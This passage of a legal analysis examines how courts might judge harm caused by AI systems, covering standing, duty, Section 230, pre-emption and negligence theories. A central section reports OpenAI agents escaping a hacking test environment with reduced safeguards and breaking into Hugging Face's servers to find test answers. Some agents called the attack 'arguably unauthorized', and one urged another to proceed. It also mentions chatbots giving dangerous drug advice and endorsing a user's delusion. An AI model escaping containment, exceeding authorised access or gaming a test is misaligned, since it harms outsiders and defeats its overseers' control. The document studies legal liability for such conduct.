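The power company case reached the Supreme Court as *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). The justices split four to four on whether federal courts could hear it, which left the appeals court's ruling on that point standing. They then unanimously rejected the claim because the Clean Air Act had given the Environmental Protection Agency the job of regulating these emissions. Under this doctrine, which lawyers call displacement, federal judges stop making common law about a subject once Congress has legislated on it.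 *Kivalina* ended the same way on appeal in 2012.

Displacement would not help AI developers much. It requires a federal statute on the subject, and it removes only federal common law. When climate plaintiffs lost federal common law claims this way, they sued under state law, often in state courts.

The Supreme Court is now considering whether that route is open. The city of Boulder, Colorado, and Boulder County sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018. The state's highest court held in May 2025 that federal law did not pre-empt, or override, the claims, according to Columbia Law School's *Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Fossil Fuel Companies Appeal* (2026). The order in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026) lists two questions. The first is whether federal law rules out state-law claims over interstate and international emissions. The second, which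 the justices added themselves, is whether they have jurisdiction to hear the case yet.

Neither question mentions political questions, but the companies' argument has a similar theme. Law360's *Oil Cos. Insist High Court Must End Colo. Climate Suit* reports that they told the Court that letting the suit proceed would allow juries to decide energy policy. At the hearing on 5 October 2026, the companies' broadest claim was that the structure of the Constitution bars a state from applying its law to conduct elsewhere, even if it causes harm in the state. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) describes sceptical responses from Kagan, who asked where the text or precedent for this was, and Roberts, who observed that people often sue at home over injuries caused by conduct in other states. Justice Brett Kavanaugh was more receptive and said Boulder faced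 a "wall of precedents" on interstate pollution. Several justices asked whether they should wait for the Colorado courts to finish.

The Court had not ruled by early December. If it adopts the companies' constitutional argument, AI developers could try to use it too, since they offer the same model in every state. A ruling based on the Clean Air Act would help developers only if a federal statute governed AI in a similar way.

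### AI used in war

Courts have applied the political question doctrine to private companies most readily in suits about war. In *Carmichael v. Kellogg, Brown & Root* (2009), a contractor's truck rolled over in a military convoy in Iraq and left an American sergeant with severe brain damage. His wife sued the contractor and its driver for negligence. The army had chosen the route, the speed and the distance between vehicles. The appeals court held that the case was a political question because it saw no way to judge the driver without also judging those orders. Negligence is a manageable standard for an ordinary road accident, but it was unmanageable here because the army had made the important choices.

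Two years earlier, in *McMahon v. Presidential Airways* (2007), the same court allowed a suit over the crash of a contractor's plane carrying American soldiers in Afghanistan. The contractor had not shown that a court would need to second-guess military decisions to judge how it had planned and flown the route.

Whether a court can hear a case can also depend on how state law divides damages. In *Harris v. Kellogg Brown & Root* (2013), an appeals court allowed a suit by the parents of a soldier electrocuted by faulty wiring in a Baghdad shower. But it warned that part of the case could become nonjusticiable if the applicable state law made each wrongdoer pay according to its share of the fault, because the jury would then have to assess the military's share.

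The political question doctrine can protect a company even when it was not following military orders. In *Corrie v. Caterpillar* (2007), families sued Caterpillar for selling bulldozers that the Israeli military used to demolish homes. The appeals court declined to hear the case because the United States had paid for the bulldozers, and a ruling for the families would in effect have condemned that decision.

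Howe (2019) argues in *Congress's War Powers and the Political Question Doctrine After Smith v. Obama* that courts should not review the wisdom of a choice the law leaves to political actors, but can decide whether an official had legal authority to make it. In 2016 Nathan Smith, an army captain, sued on the ground that Congress had not authorised the campaign against the Islamic State. The trial judge dismissed the suit partly as a political question. Howe thinks this was a mistake, because courts normally decide what Congress has authorised. The case became moot on appeal, and the ruling no longer stands.

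Suppose a military AI system labels a bus as a missile launcher, and the survivors of the resulting strike sue its developer. If officers chose how confident the system had to be before anyone could fire, a court may find it impossible to separate their decision from the developer's. But if the developer delivered a model that had failed the accuracy test in its contract, the court could compare the model with the contract. The developer would also have a defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which protects a military supplier from design claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. The developer can lose this protection if its model did not meet the specifications, and a judge can usually check that without deciding whether the strike was wise.

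### Public nuisance

Outside military cases, public nuisance is the tort most likely to draw the objection that judges are making policy. It suits governments dealing with a widespread problem, because they can sue for the harm to the public as a whole instead of proving each resident's injury. They can also ask for abatement, which requires the defendant to fix the problem or pay to have it fixed.

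The Oklahoma Supreme Court rejected one such attempt in 2021. A trial judge had ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards the state's response to opioid addiction because of how it had marketed its painkillers. The higher court reversed, saying that Oklahoma nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products. It reasoned that the company had not interfered with a right belonging to the public as a whole, did not control the pills after selling them, and could have faced endless liability. The court also objected that the trial judge had in effect created and funded government programmes, which was the legislature's job. This reasoning is close to Roberts's, but the court was interpreting a state tort and did not hold that the dispute was a political question.

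California's courts accepted a similar theory against makers of lead paint. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeals court upheld a finding that three companies had helped create a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The court limited their responsibility to homes built before 1951, because the evidence did not show that the promotion had led people to use lead paint in later ones. The trial judge therefore had to recalculate a $1.15 billion fund for removing the hazard.

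The California rule gives a court a definite test, because the plaintiff must prove that the company knew of the hazard and promoted the hazardous use anyway. Selling a dangerous product is not enough. A city could try to use this rule against an AI company if, for example, the company advertised an agent for unsupervised work on hospital networks after its own tests showed that the agent damaged such networks. A general complaint that AI makes cyberattacks easier would be far weaker, even in California. Oklahoma's objection about control is weaker against a company that runs its model on its own servers, since it can usually change the model or cut off a customer after the sale. The objection is stronger if the company has published the model for anyone to download.

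### Who has standing to sue

A private person who brings a nuisance claim in federal court must first establish standing, which requires a personal injury. A Hawaii resident and AI safety advocate named Hunt asked a federal judge to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. Hunt claimed public nuisance and defective design, among other claims, and alleged harm to Hawaii's economy, culture and safety. The judge dismissed the suit in September 2025 for lack of standing, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Hunt's knowledge of AI safety did not amount to a personal injury. The judge allowed Hunt to rewrite four of the five claims, so a court might still hear them.

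Gentithes sees a risk that standing will become harder for anyone to establish in disputes over new technology, including AI. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court asked whether courts had traditionally heard disputes of the same kind, and a new problem has no such tradition. The concern seems overstated for people who have lost money, property or a relative, because courts have always recognised those injuries. The concern is more serious for plaintiffs who complain of risk, loss of trust or harm to society.

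State courts can be more generous about standing. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September 2026 after the company's agents broke into the AI firm Hugging Face. It wants an order forbidding unauthorised access to computers, not damages. Since Hugging Face is not a party, LASST needs an injury of its own. It says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

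This claim would probably fail in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical groups opposed to abortion challenged looser rules for the drug mifepristone, saying the change had led them to spend money on studies and petitions. The justices unanimously found no standing and said that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". They distinguished an older case in which a company's lies about vacant apartments had directly interfered with a housing group's counselling service. LASST would have to show that the hack had similarly disrupted its existing work.

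California's Unfair Competition Law, under which LASST is suing, requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association said that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The state's highest court held that staff time could count as lost money or property if the group spent it responding to a threat to its mission, but not if the group spent it preparing the lawsuit.

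LASST has a real chance of getting past this stage, but the details of its spending matter. Its staff resemble the staff in the Aetna case if they put other projects aside to help people assess the damage from the hack, but not if they mostly researched a complaint against OpenAI.

A state attorney general can usually avoid this difficulty by suing on the public's behalf. Florida's attorney general did so in June 2026, suing OpenAI in state court (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026).

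### No duty

A judge decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care and can rule that no duty exists in a whole class of cases. A plaintiff with an obvious injury can therefore lose before a jury considers whether the company was careful. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a man fell on dark stairs in his apartment building during New York's 1977 blackout. The landlord had the contract for electricity in that part of the building. New York's highest court held that the power company owed the tenant no duty there, although a jury in another case had found it grossly negligent in causing the blackout. The judges worried about liability to millions of people and limited the duty to the company's own customers.

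A judge can refuse a category of tort claims because liability would be hard to contain, however careless the defendant was. This is the closest that tort law comes to *Rucho*, but the refusal applies only in the state concerned, and that state's courts or legislature can change it.

OpenAI argues that it could not have known the plans of the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It was responding to a woman who says ChatGPT encouraged him. Courts are usually reluctant to hold people responsible for someone else's crime, but they make exceptions for some relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that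 person. A company with millions of users does not know each of them as a therapist knows a patient, though it may have a far fuller record of what they wrote.

A company's argument that it owed no duty is much weaker when its own AI agent does the damage. If a firm gives an agent access to a client's tax records and the agent deletes them, the firm cannot easily describe the deletion as a stranger's crime.

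### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user defames a neighbour on a social network, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not the network. A service loses this protection when it helps create the unlawful content. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), an appeals court denied a website protection for questions it had written that required people seeking a room to state their sex and whether they had children.

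A chatbot normally composes its answers rather than passing on someone else's finished message, so the company behind it looks more like the author. At the hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not protect text an AI system generates. The company's best reply is that the model is summarising or repeating what other people wrote. This could work when a search tool quotes a false statement from a web page, but it is much less convincing when the model made the statement up. An agent that deletes files is not publishing anything, so Section 230 would be an odd defence to a claim over the deletion.

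The First Amendment could protect companies even when Section 230 does not. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. An appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product or to require the publisher to check them, partly because it feared discouraging the spread of ideas. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which pilots use much as they use a compass, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product.

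A chatbot's advice about wild mushrooms resembles the encyclopedia in *Winter*, although the publisher in that case had not written the book. An agent carrying out a task is more like an aeronautical chart, which the *Winter* court compared to a physical product. Courts have not settled which of the two a chatbot's conversation more closely resembles. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the judge was not prepared to hold at the motion-to-dismiss stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

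### Federal pre-emption of state law

Congress can also override state tort law, either expressly or when a court finds that a state rule conflicts with a federal one. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, so the Supreme Court held that a state could not make Honda liable for choosing a device other than an airbag. The claim failed even though a jury could easily have decided it.

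A developer needs some federal law to make this argument. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not cancel any state law, so the government's lawyers still have to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with a federal statute, a valid regulation or the Constitution.

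*Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, which the law professor Bernard Bell wrote for Notice & Comment while the order was still a draft, explains why existing statutes may not be enough to displace state law. The draft had suggested using the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. Courts are supposed to presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law, though they often ignore this presumption. They also no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute as they once did, and they expect Congress to be clear when it gives an agency authority over a question of great economic importance.

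Plaintiffs were still relying on state law in the autumn of 2026. Constantin reports that LASST's complaint cites AB 316, a California statute that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm on its own. If Congress passes a pre-emption statute, its wording will determine whether ordinary negligence suits survive. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court read a ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices to cover tort duties as well as state regulations. A ban on state "requirements" for AI could therefore block the client's suit over the tax records, even though negligence law was not written with AI in mind.

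The government can also challenge state AI laws under the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. When a state law treats local and outside businesses alike, judges weigh its burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, a test Scalia thought senseless.

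Bell argues that when the executive branch sues to strike down state AI laws, courts should dismiss the suits as political questions. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce, and he says there is arguably no manageable standard for deciding what national AI policy should be. He thinks that if Congress has not acted, the President should have to ask it for a law rather than ask a judge to strike down a state's. The same doctrine that a developer might use against an injured plaintiff would then protect the state laws that help plaintiffs.

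Bell acknowledges that his argument faces a difficulty, because courts normally cannot decide a political question no matter who sues, yet private businesses regularly bring the same kind of challenge. A judge who can weigh burdens against benefits when a software company sues can do the same when the Justice Department sues. Bell's concern about Congress's role may be sound, but it is more about who is suing than about whether a standard exists. Even if courts accepted his argument, an AI company could file the same challenge in its own name.

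## Judging an AI agent's act by the law that binds people

If no such objection ends the case, the judge still needs a test for wrong behaviour. The simplest test is whether the agent's act would be a tort or a crime if a person had done it. People may not break into a stranger's computer, trick a customer out of money or spread a false story that a neighbour is a thief. Under this test, an AI agent may not do these things either, and if it does, the court then decides which company is liable.

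The test has the baseline that the plaintiffs in *Rucho* lacked, because legislatures and courts had settled these rules before anyone built an AI agent. It also seldom needs a numerical threshold, since a single break-in is enough to violate the law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about the federal hacking statute, the Supreme Court described access as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either may or may not enter a computer system or a part of it.

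The clear rule in *Van Buren* leaves some misuse outside the federal statute. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use, and the Court held that he had not broken the statute. An agent with access to all of an accounting firm's files could misuse a client's tax records without committing that federal offence. California's computer-access statute covers more conduct. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Christensen* (2015) that people can break it by knowingly taking data without permission, even from a computer they are allowed to use.

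### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

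The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198. OpenAI described the intrusion as a warning that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

AI models often write out their reasoning as they work. Some of these agents wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be outside their assignment. One paused after writing that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

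OpenAI had some warning, because one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the company opened a security incident over related activity, made repairs and restarted the tests. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident did not yet understand what the agents had been doing. It says its monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it, and that staff connected the two events the next day.

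### Two lawsuits over one intrusion

Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, has not sued. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* described a suit as unlikely because the two companies had spent the previous fortnight praising each other. LASST sued on 29 September and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 16 November, both in San Francisco Superior Court.

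LASST's suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can show that a practice is unlawful by proving a breach of some other law. LASST needs this route because the computer-access statute itself lets only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data sue. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) lists three alleged breaches of that statute:

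- OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission, or caused something else to access them.
- It took or used data from them without permission.
- It introduced a "computer contaminant", a term that covers viruses and similar code.

LASST also alleges that OpenAI's practices were unfair, whether or not they broke the statute, because OpenAI made risky choices and left other people to bear the harm. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the alleged choices include switching off safeguards and giving the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. Constantin reports LASST's claim that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

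California Attorney General Bonta brings two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). On the unfair competition claim, he alleges that OpenAI misled the public because it promised secure test environments and close monitoring but removed safeguards, broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. On the nuisance claim, he alleges that this testing endangers everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. He also says that OpenAI has obstructed his investigation, and that it admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

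Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI. He calls "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" "entirely foreseeable", given how the company chose to test models it knew to be dangerous. His case therefore depends less than LASST's on whether the agents did something that would be a crime for a person. A court can decide the deception claim by comparing OpenAI's promises with its practice.

OpenAI says LASST's suit has no merit. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that California appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. No ruling in either case had come to light by early December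 2026.

### Who acted "knowingly"?

The computer-access statute is section 502 of California's Penal Code. For the broadest offence it alleges, LASST must prove that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed a computer or caused one to be accessed. Although section 502 is part of a criminal code, the standard of proof in LASST's suit is the same as in a negligence case.

Two of these elements look fairly easy to prove. OpenAI accepts that its agents got into Hugging Face's systems. It built the agents, set their task and ran them. Anyone may use the public parts of Hugging Face's site, but nobody gave the agents permission to run commands on its servers.

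Knowledge is the element that is hard to prove. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that someone who hacks a website must also have done so knowingly. Under the Penal Code, people act knowingly if they know the facts that make their act an offence, even if they do not know that it is illegal. Showing that its staff misunderstood the law would therefore not help OpenAI, but it can argue that nobody at the company knew its agents were inside Hugging Face's computers until the attack was over.

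According to Lotz, LASST answers by alleging both that the agents themselves acted knowingly and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

The agents' written reasoning supports the first answer. If a human employee had sent an email calling the attack "arguably unauthorized", a plaintiff's lawyer would use it as evidence of knowledge. But section 502 applies to a "person", which in the Penal Code includes a company but not a computer program. The court would have to decide that the agents' reasoning amounted to knowledge and that their knowledge counted as OpenAI's. Courts routinely treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs, but no settled rule extends this to AI agents.

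Singapore's highest court dealt with a simpler version of the problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). A fault at a currency exchange had led a trading program to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that the program's owner had taken advantage of an obvious mistake. Since a program cannot know that a price is a mistake, the majority asked what its programmer knew when he wrote it, and found that he had not expected or planned for such a mistake. This approach would not help LASST, because no engineer wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face. The majority also relied on the program being deterministic, whereas AI agents often give different outputs for the same input.

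LASST's second answer relies on more familiar law. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. LASST's best evidence is what OpenAI's team saw in May. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that the company knew its agents were running amok.

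But knowing that agents had reached the internet is different from knowing that they would break into another company. A team that fails to pass on a warning is usually careless rather than wilfully blind. From what is public, LASST has a better case that OpenAI should have known than that it did know, although internal messages could change this. The case for actual knowledge would be much stronger if OpenAI repeated the July tests with the same safeguards and another intrusion followed, because OpenAI could hardly say that it was unaware of the risk.

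### The defence that section 1714.46 removes

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which AB 316 added, effective January 2026. The section bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. It would apply to OpenAI, which built and ran the agents, and also to an accounting firm that only used one.

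Courts might well have rejected that defence anyway. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, said that excuses like "AI did it" do not exist in law and that the company operating the system would probably be liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal similarly rejected the suggestion that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after the chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares.

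The California section still allows other defences, including those based on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. If a client sued over deleted tax records, the accounting firm could not defend itself by saying that the agent had decided on its own to delete them. It could still argue that an employee had deleted them first, that no careful firm would have foreseen the deletion, or that the client had carelessly thrown away its own copies.

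The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim. When OpenAI says that its staff did not know about the attack, it is denying an element of section 502, not blaming the AI. Section 1714.46 does not relieve LASST of proving that element. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which may cause LASST another difficulty. The agents broke into Hugging Face, while LASST says that it lost staff time, so OpenAI could argue that the section does not cover LASST's kind of harm.

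Judges will probably find it hardest to separate autonomy from foreseeability. A developer may say that nobody could have predicted what its model did, which comes close to saying that the model acted on its own. A judge could let the developer show what it had tested and learned before the event, and tell the jury that the model's independence is not an excuse. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that its models' actions were unforeseeable, because it was testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards and its staff had already seen agents reach the internet.

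### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI systems do not have intentions as people do. If liability depended on intention, a company might escape it by giving the work to software. They would judge AI by objective standards instead of looking for the agent's state of mind. A court would either presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its acts or ask whether the conduct met a standard such as reasonable care. The people and companies that design and use the system would be responsible, and they could not get a lower standard of care by replacing an employee with an AI agent.

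The law already treats people this way in many settings. A driver who was trying hard to be careful is still negligent if he failed to brake when a reasonable driver would have. A court interpreting a contract usually asks what a reasonable person would have taken the words to mean, not what one side secretly had in mind.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, another Yale law professor, disagrees with Ayres and Balkin about intention. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that an agent that pursues ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the sense the law requires, whether or not it is conscious. The Hugging Face agents fit his description quite well, since they searched for answers, made plans and divided up the work.

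The disagreement makes little difference to section 502. A judge cannot replace "knowingly" with "should have known" in a criminal statute, however sensible the objective standard may be; only the legislature can. Judges have much more freedom with negligence, which they developed themselves, and both sides want to use it.

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law, the first of which concerns duty. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to run an online shop, and the agent defrauds a customer to keep the shop profitable. The customer may have no negligence claim against the agent's developer, even if the developer trained it carelessly, because people generally owe strangers no duty to avoid causing them purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on a careless audit, and New York's highest court did not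 let it recover from the accountants for negligence. The law limits claims for emotional harm in a similar way.

Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do what intentional tort law or criminal law would forbid a person to do. The defrauded customer could then sue, but would have to prove that the developer had been careless.

His second change, the malfunction rule, would make carelessness easier to prove. It would apply when a model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. The plaintiff could then take the question of breach to a jury without an expert witness or any other evidence of what the developer did wrong.

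Courts have long allowed a similar inference in accident cases. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not say what the warehouse workers had done wrong, but the court held that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone is careless. Product liability law allows the same kind of inference when a product fails in a way that usually means a defect.

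The plaintiff would still have to prove that the model behaved as alleged and that this caused an injury the law recognises. The developer could dispute any of this, or show that it had tested, restricted and monitored the model properly. The jury could believe the developer, since the rule lets jurors infer carelessness but does not require them to. Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger version of the rule, in which the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

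Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence under the milder version. A jury could infer carelessness from the intrusion because it closely resembles a crime. OpenAI could point to its controls and monitoring in its defense, and Hugging Face could point to the reduced safeguards and the missed warning in May. Proof of what OpenAI's staff knew would be useful but no longer required. Product liability would fit badly because the model mainly responsible was for internal use and OpenAI had not sold it.

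The rule may not change many results. Ramakrishnan expects that when a model behaves outrageously, the plaintiff can usually find enough evidence of carelessness. The rule would spare plaintiffs some of the cost of finding it, which should also improve their settlement offers. More broadly, the threat of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and he thinks regulation is needed for that reason. The LASST suit illustrates the problem because, as Bot Mutiny notes, much of LASST's account comes from OpenAI's own technical report and an independent report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

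The case for the malfunction rule depends on whether careful developers can normally prevent this sort of behaviour. Pusateri's remark that every major lab faces the same challenge suggests that they cannot. If so, the inference would be unfair, and the stronger version of the rule would come close to making developers liable however careful they had been. But a developer that cannot stop its models from misbehaving in a test may still be able to keep them away from other people's computers. The inference therefore seems fair when an agent attacks an outsider, and weaker when a model does something strange that nobody has seen before.

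### Treating the developer as an employer

Under vicarious liability, employers have to pay for torts their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers were careful. Some scholars would apply this rule to AI agents, so that a plaintiff could recover without proving that the company made a mistake.

Employer liability would suit the Hugging Face case better than most. OpenAI ran the agents itself, and they broke in while working on a task it had given them. OpenAI could reply that cheating defeated the purpose of the test, but an employer does not escape liability for an employee's dishonest work just because it would have disapproved.

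Ramakrishnan accepts that vicarious liability could fill some of the gaps in negligence law, and sees little conceptual difficulty in applying it when an agent does something that would be an intentional tort if a person did it. He has several objections to using it more widely. One is that employers are usually not liable for acts unrelated to the job, so an agent that committed an unrelated fraud might leave the victim with no claim. Another is that if a stranger downloads a publicly available model, runs it on his own computer, and it falsely calls someone an arsonist, the model is not working for its developer. The developer could still be liable for negligence if it was careless in releasing the model without safeguards.

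Vicarious liability can also make the result depend on technical details that should not matter. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe. If it made the answer up, a court might compare it to a careless professional. If it copied the answer from a database the developer supplied, the court would have to ask whether the chatbot should have trusted the database. Ramakrishnan thinks this is absurd, because the developer chose the database and should be responsible if it chose carelessly.

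He gives a similar example with two chatbots on the same website. A user tells the first one things that suggest she is suicidal. A week later she asks the second for information that could help her harm herself, and it answers without access to the earlier conversation. The second chatbot may have acted reasonably given the information it had, so the company would not be vicariously liable. A court hearing a negligence claim could ask whether the company should have shared the warning between its systems.

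These objections are strongest when the complaint is that the AI was careless. They are much weaker when a company's own agents break into someone's computers during assigned work. In that case, the choice between vicarious liability and the malfunction rule is mostly about who should bear the cost when a careful company's agent does harm. Under vicarious liability the company pays, while under the malfunction rule it can avoid paying by showing that it took reasonable care.

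### Bad advice, flattery and poor judgment

Much of the harm people blame on AI does not resemble a break-in or a fraud. In May 2026, for example, the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued OpenAI over his overdose, alleging that ChatGPT recommended a dangerous mixture of drugs. "If ChatGPT had been a person, it would be behind bars today," they say, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

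That depends on which person the court compares ChatGPT to. A doctor who gave a patient this advice could face a malpractice suit and perhaps criminal charges. A friend who gave it would often face neither, and the publisher of a book containing it might be protected, as the mushroom encyclopedia's publisher was in *Winter*. ChatGPT can resemble all three in a single conversation. The court therefore has to choose a human role before it can apply the law that binds people, and existing law does not specify which one.

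Some harmful conversations do have a fairly close match in existing law. California makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage someone to commit suicide. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court of Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a woman who, as a teenager, had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide. A chatbot that urged a user to die would be acting similarly, although "deliberately" raises the same difficulty as "knowingly".

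Flattery is harder to match to a human offence. Ramakrishnan discusses a chatbot that agrees with a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him. The user then kills her. A person who agreed with him to keep the peace would usually have committed no offence. The chatbot's behaviour is still alarming, partly because a company can make the same mistake with very many users at once.

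The test does not settle the case of the deleted tax records either. If a clerk mistakes the only copy for a duplicate and deletes it, that is not a crime. The clerk has done wrong only if a careful clerk would have checked, so the court must still ask what reasonable care requires. A jury can probably answer that for an agent doing a clerk's job. The question is harder when a model suggests a medical diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could examine. Ramakrishnan thinks it may make no sense to call the model itself negligent in that case.

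His malfunction rule also applies to behaviour that resembles no human offence but clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. This second trigger would cover the chatbot that endorsed the delusion, but it loses much of the certainty that made the human comparison attractive. California's highest court faced a similar problem with cars in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). It held that jurors may rely on ordinary consumers' expectations only if everyday experience is enough to judge how safely the product should perform. Most people would expect a chatbot not to encourage a killing, but they are less likely to agree on how firmly it should contradict a user who is wrong.

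Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases mostly do not rely on comparing the chatbot to a person. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed over the death of Alice Carrier, includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Jurors could decide all of these without asking what crime ChatGPT would have committed if it had been a person, but they would need another standard for how ChatGPT should have behaved.

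## Judging a developer by its own published rules

Part of the standard may come from the developer's own statements. AI companies tell customers what their products do, publish documents on how their models should behave, and describe the tests they run before a release. A court could compare what a developer or its system did with what the developer said.

Kagan made a similar comparison in *Rucho* when she measured maps against each state's own districting criteria. Her approach is easier to apply to companies because every state already has a statute against deceptive business practices, so a judge who holds a company to its published rules is following the legislature. But Roberts objected that defendants would be setting their own baseline, and that objection applies equally to companies.

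The legal effect of breaking a published rule depends on where the company published it. A false statement to customers can be deception. A document on model behaviour may help show that a system departed from its intended design. Some statutes require large developers to publish a safety framework and penalise them for not following it.

### Promises to customers

In Florida, a statement or omission is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable customer and leave that customer worse off. The Florida Attorney General relies on this test in the June 2026 suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A judge can apply it by determining what the company said, what was true, and how a reasonable customer would have understood the statement, without deciding how much risk an AI company may take.

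One of Florida's claims is that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. The state contrasts this with the 2024 launch of GPT-4o, alleging that OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a Google release and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. It adds that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework called for extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, including by outside auditors.

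OpenAI could answer the last point by pointing out that it rated GPT-4o as medium risk, so the stricter steps may not have applied. "Adequate" is also vague, and Florida's case would be stronger if OpenAI had told customers how long it tested each model or what the tests covered.

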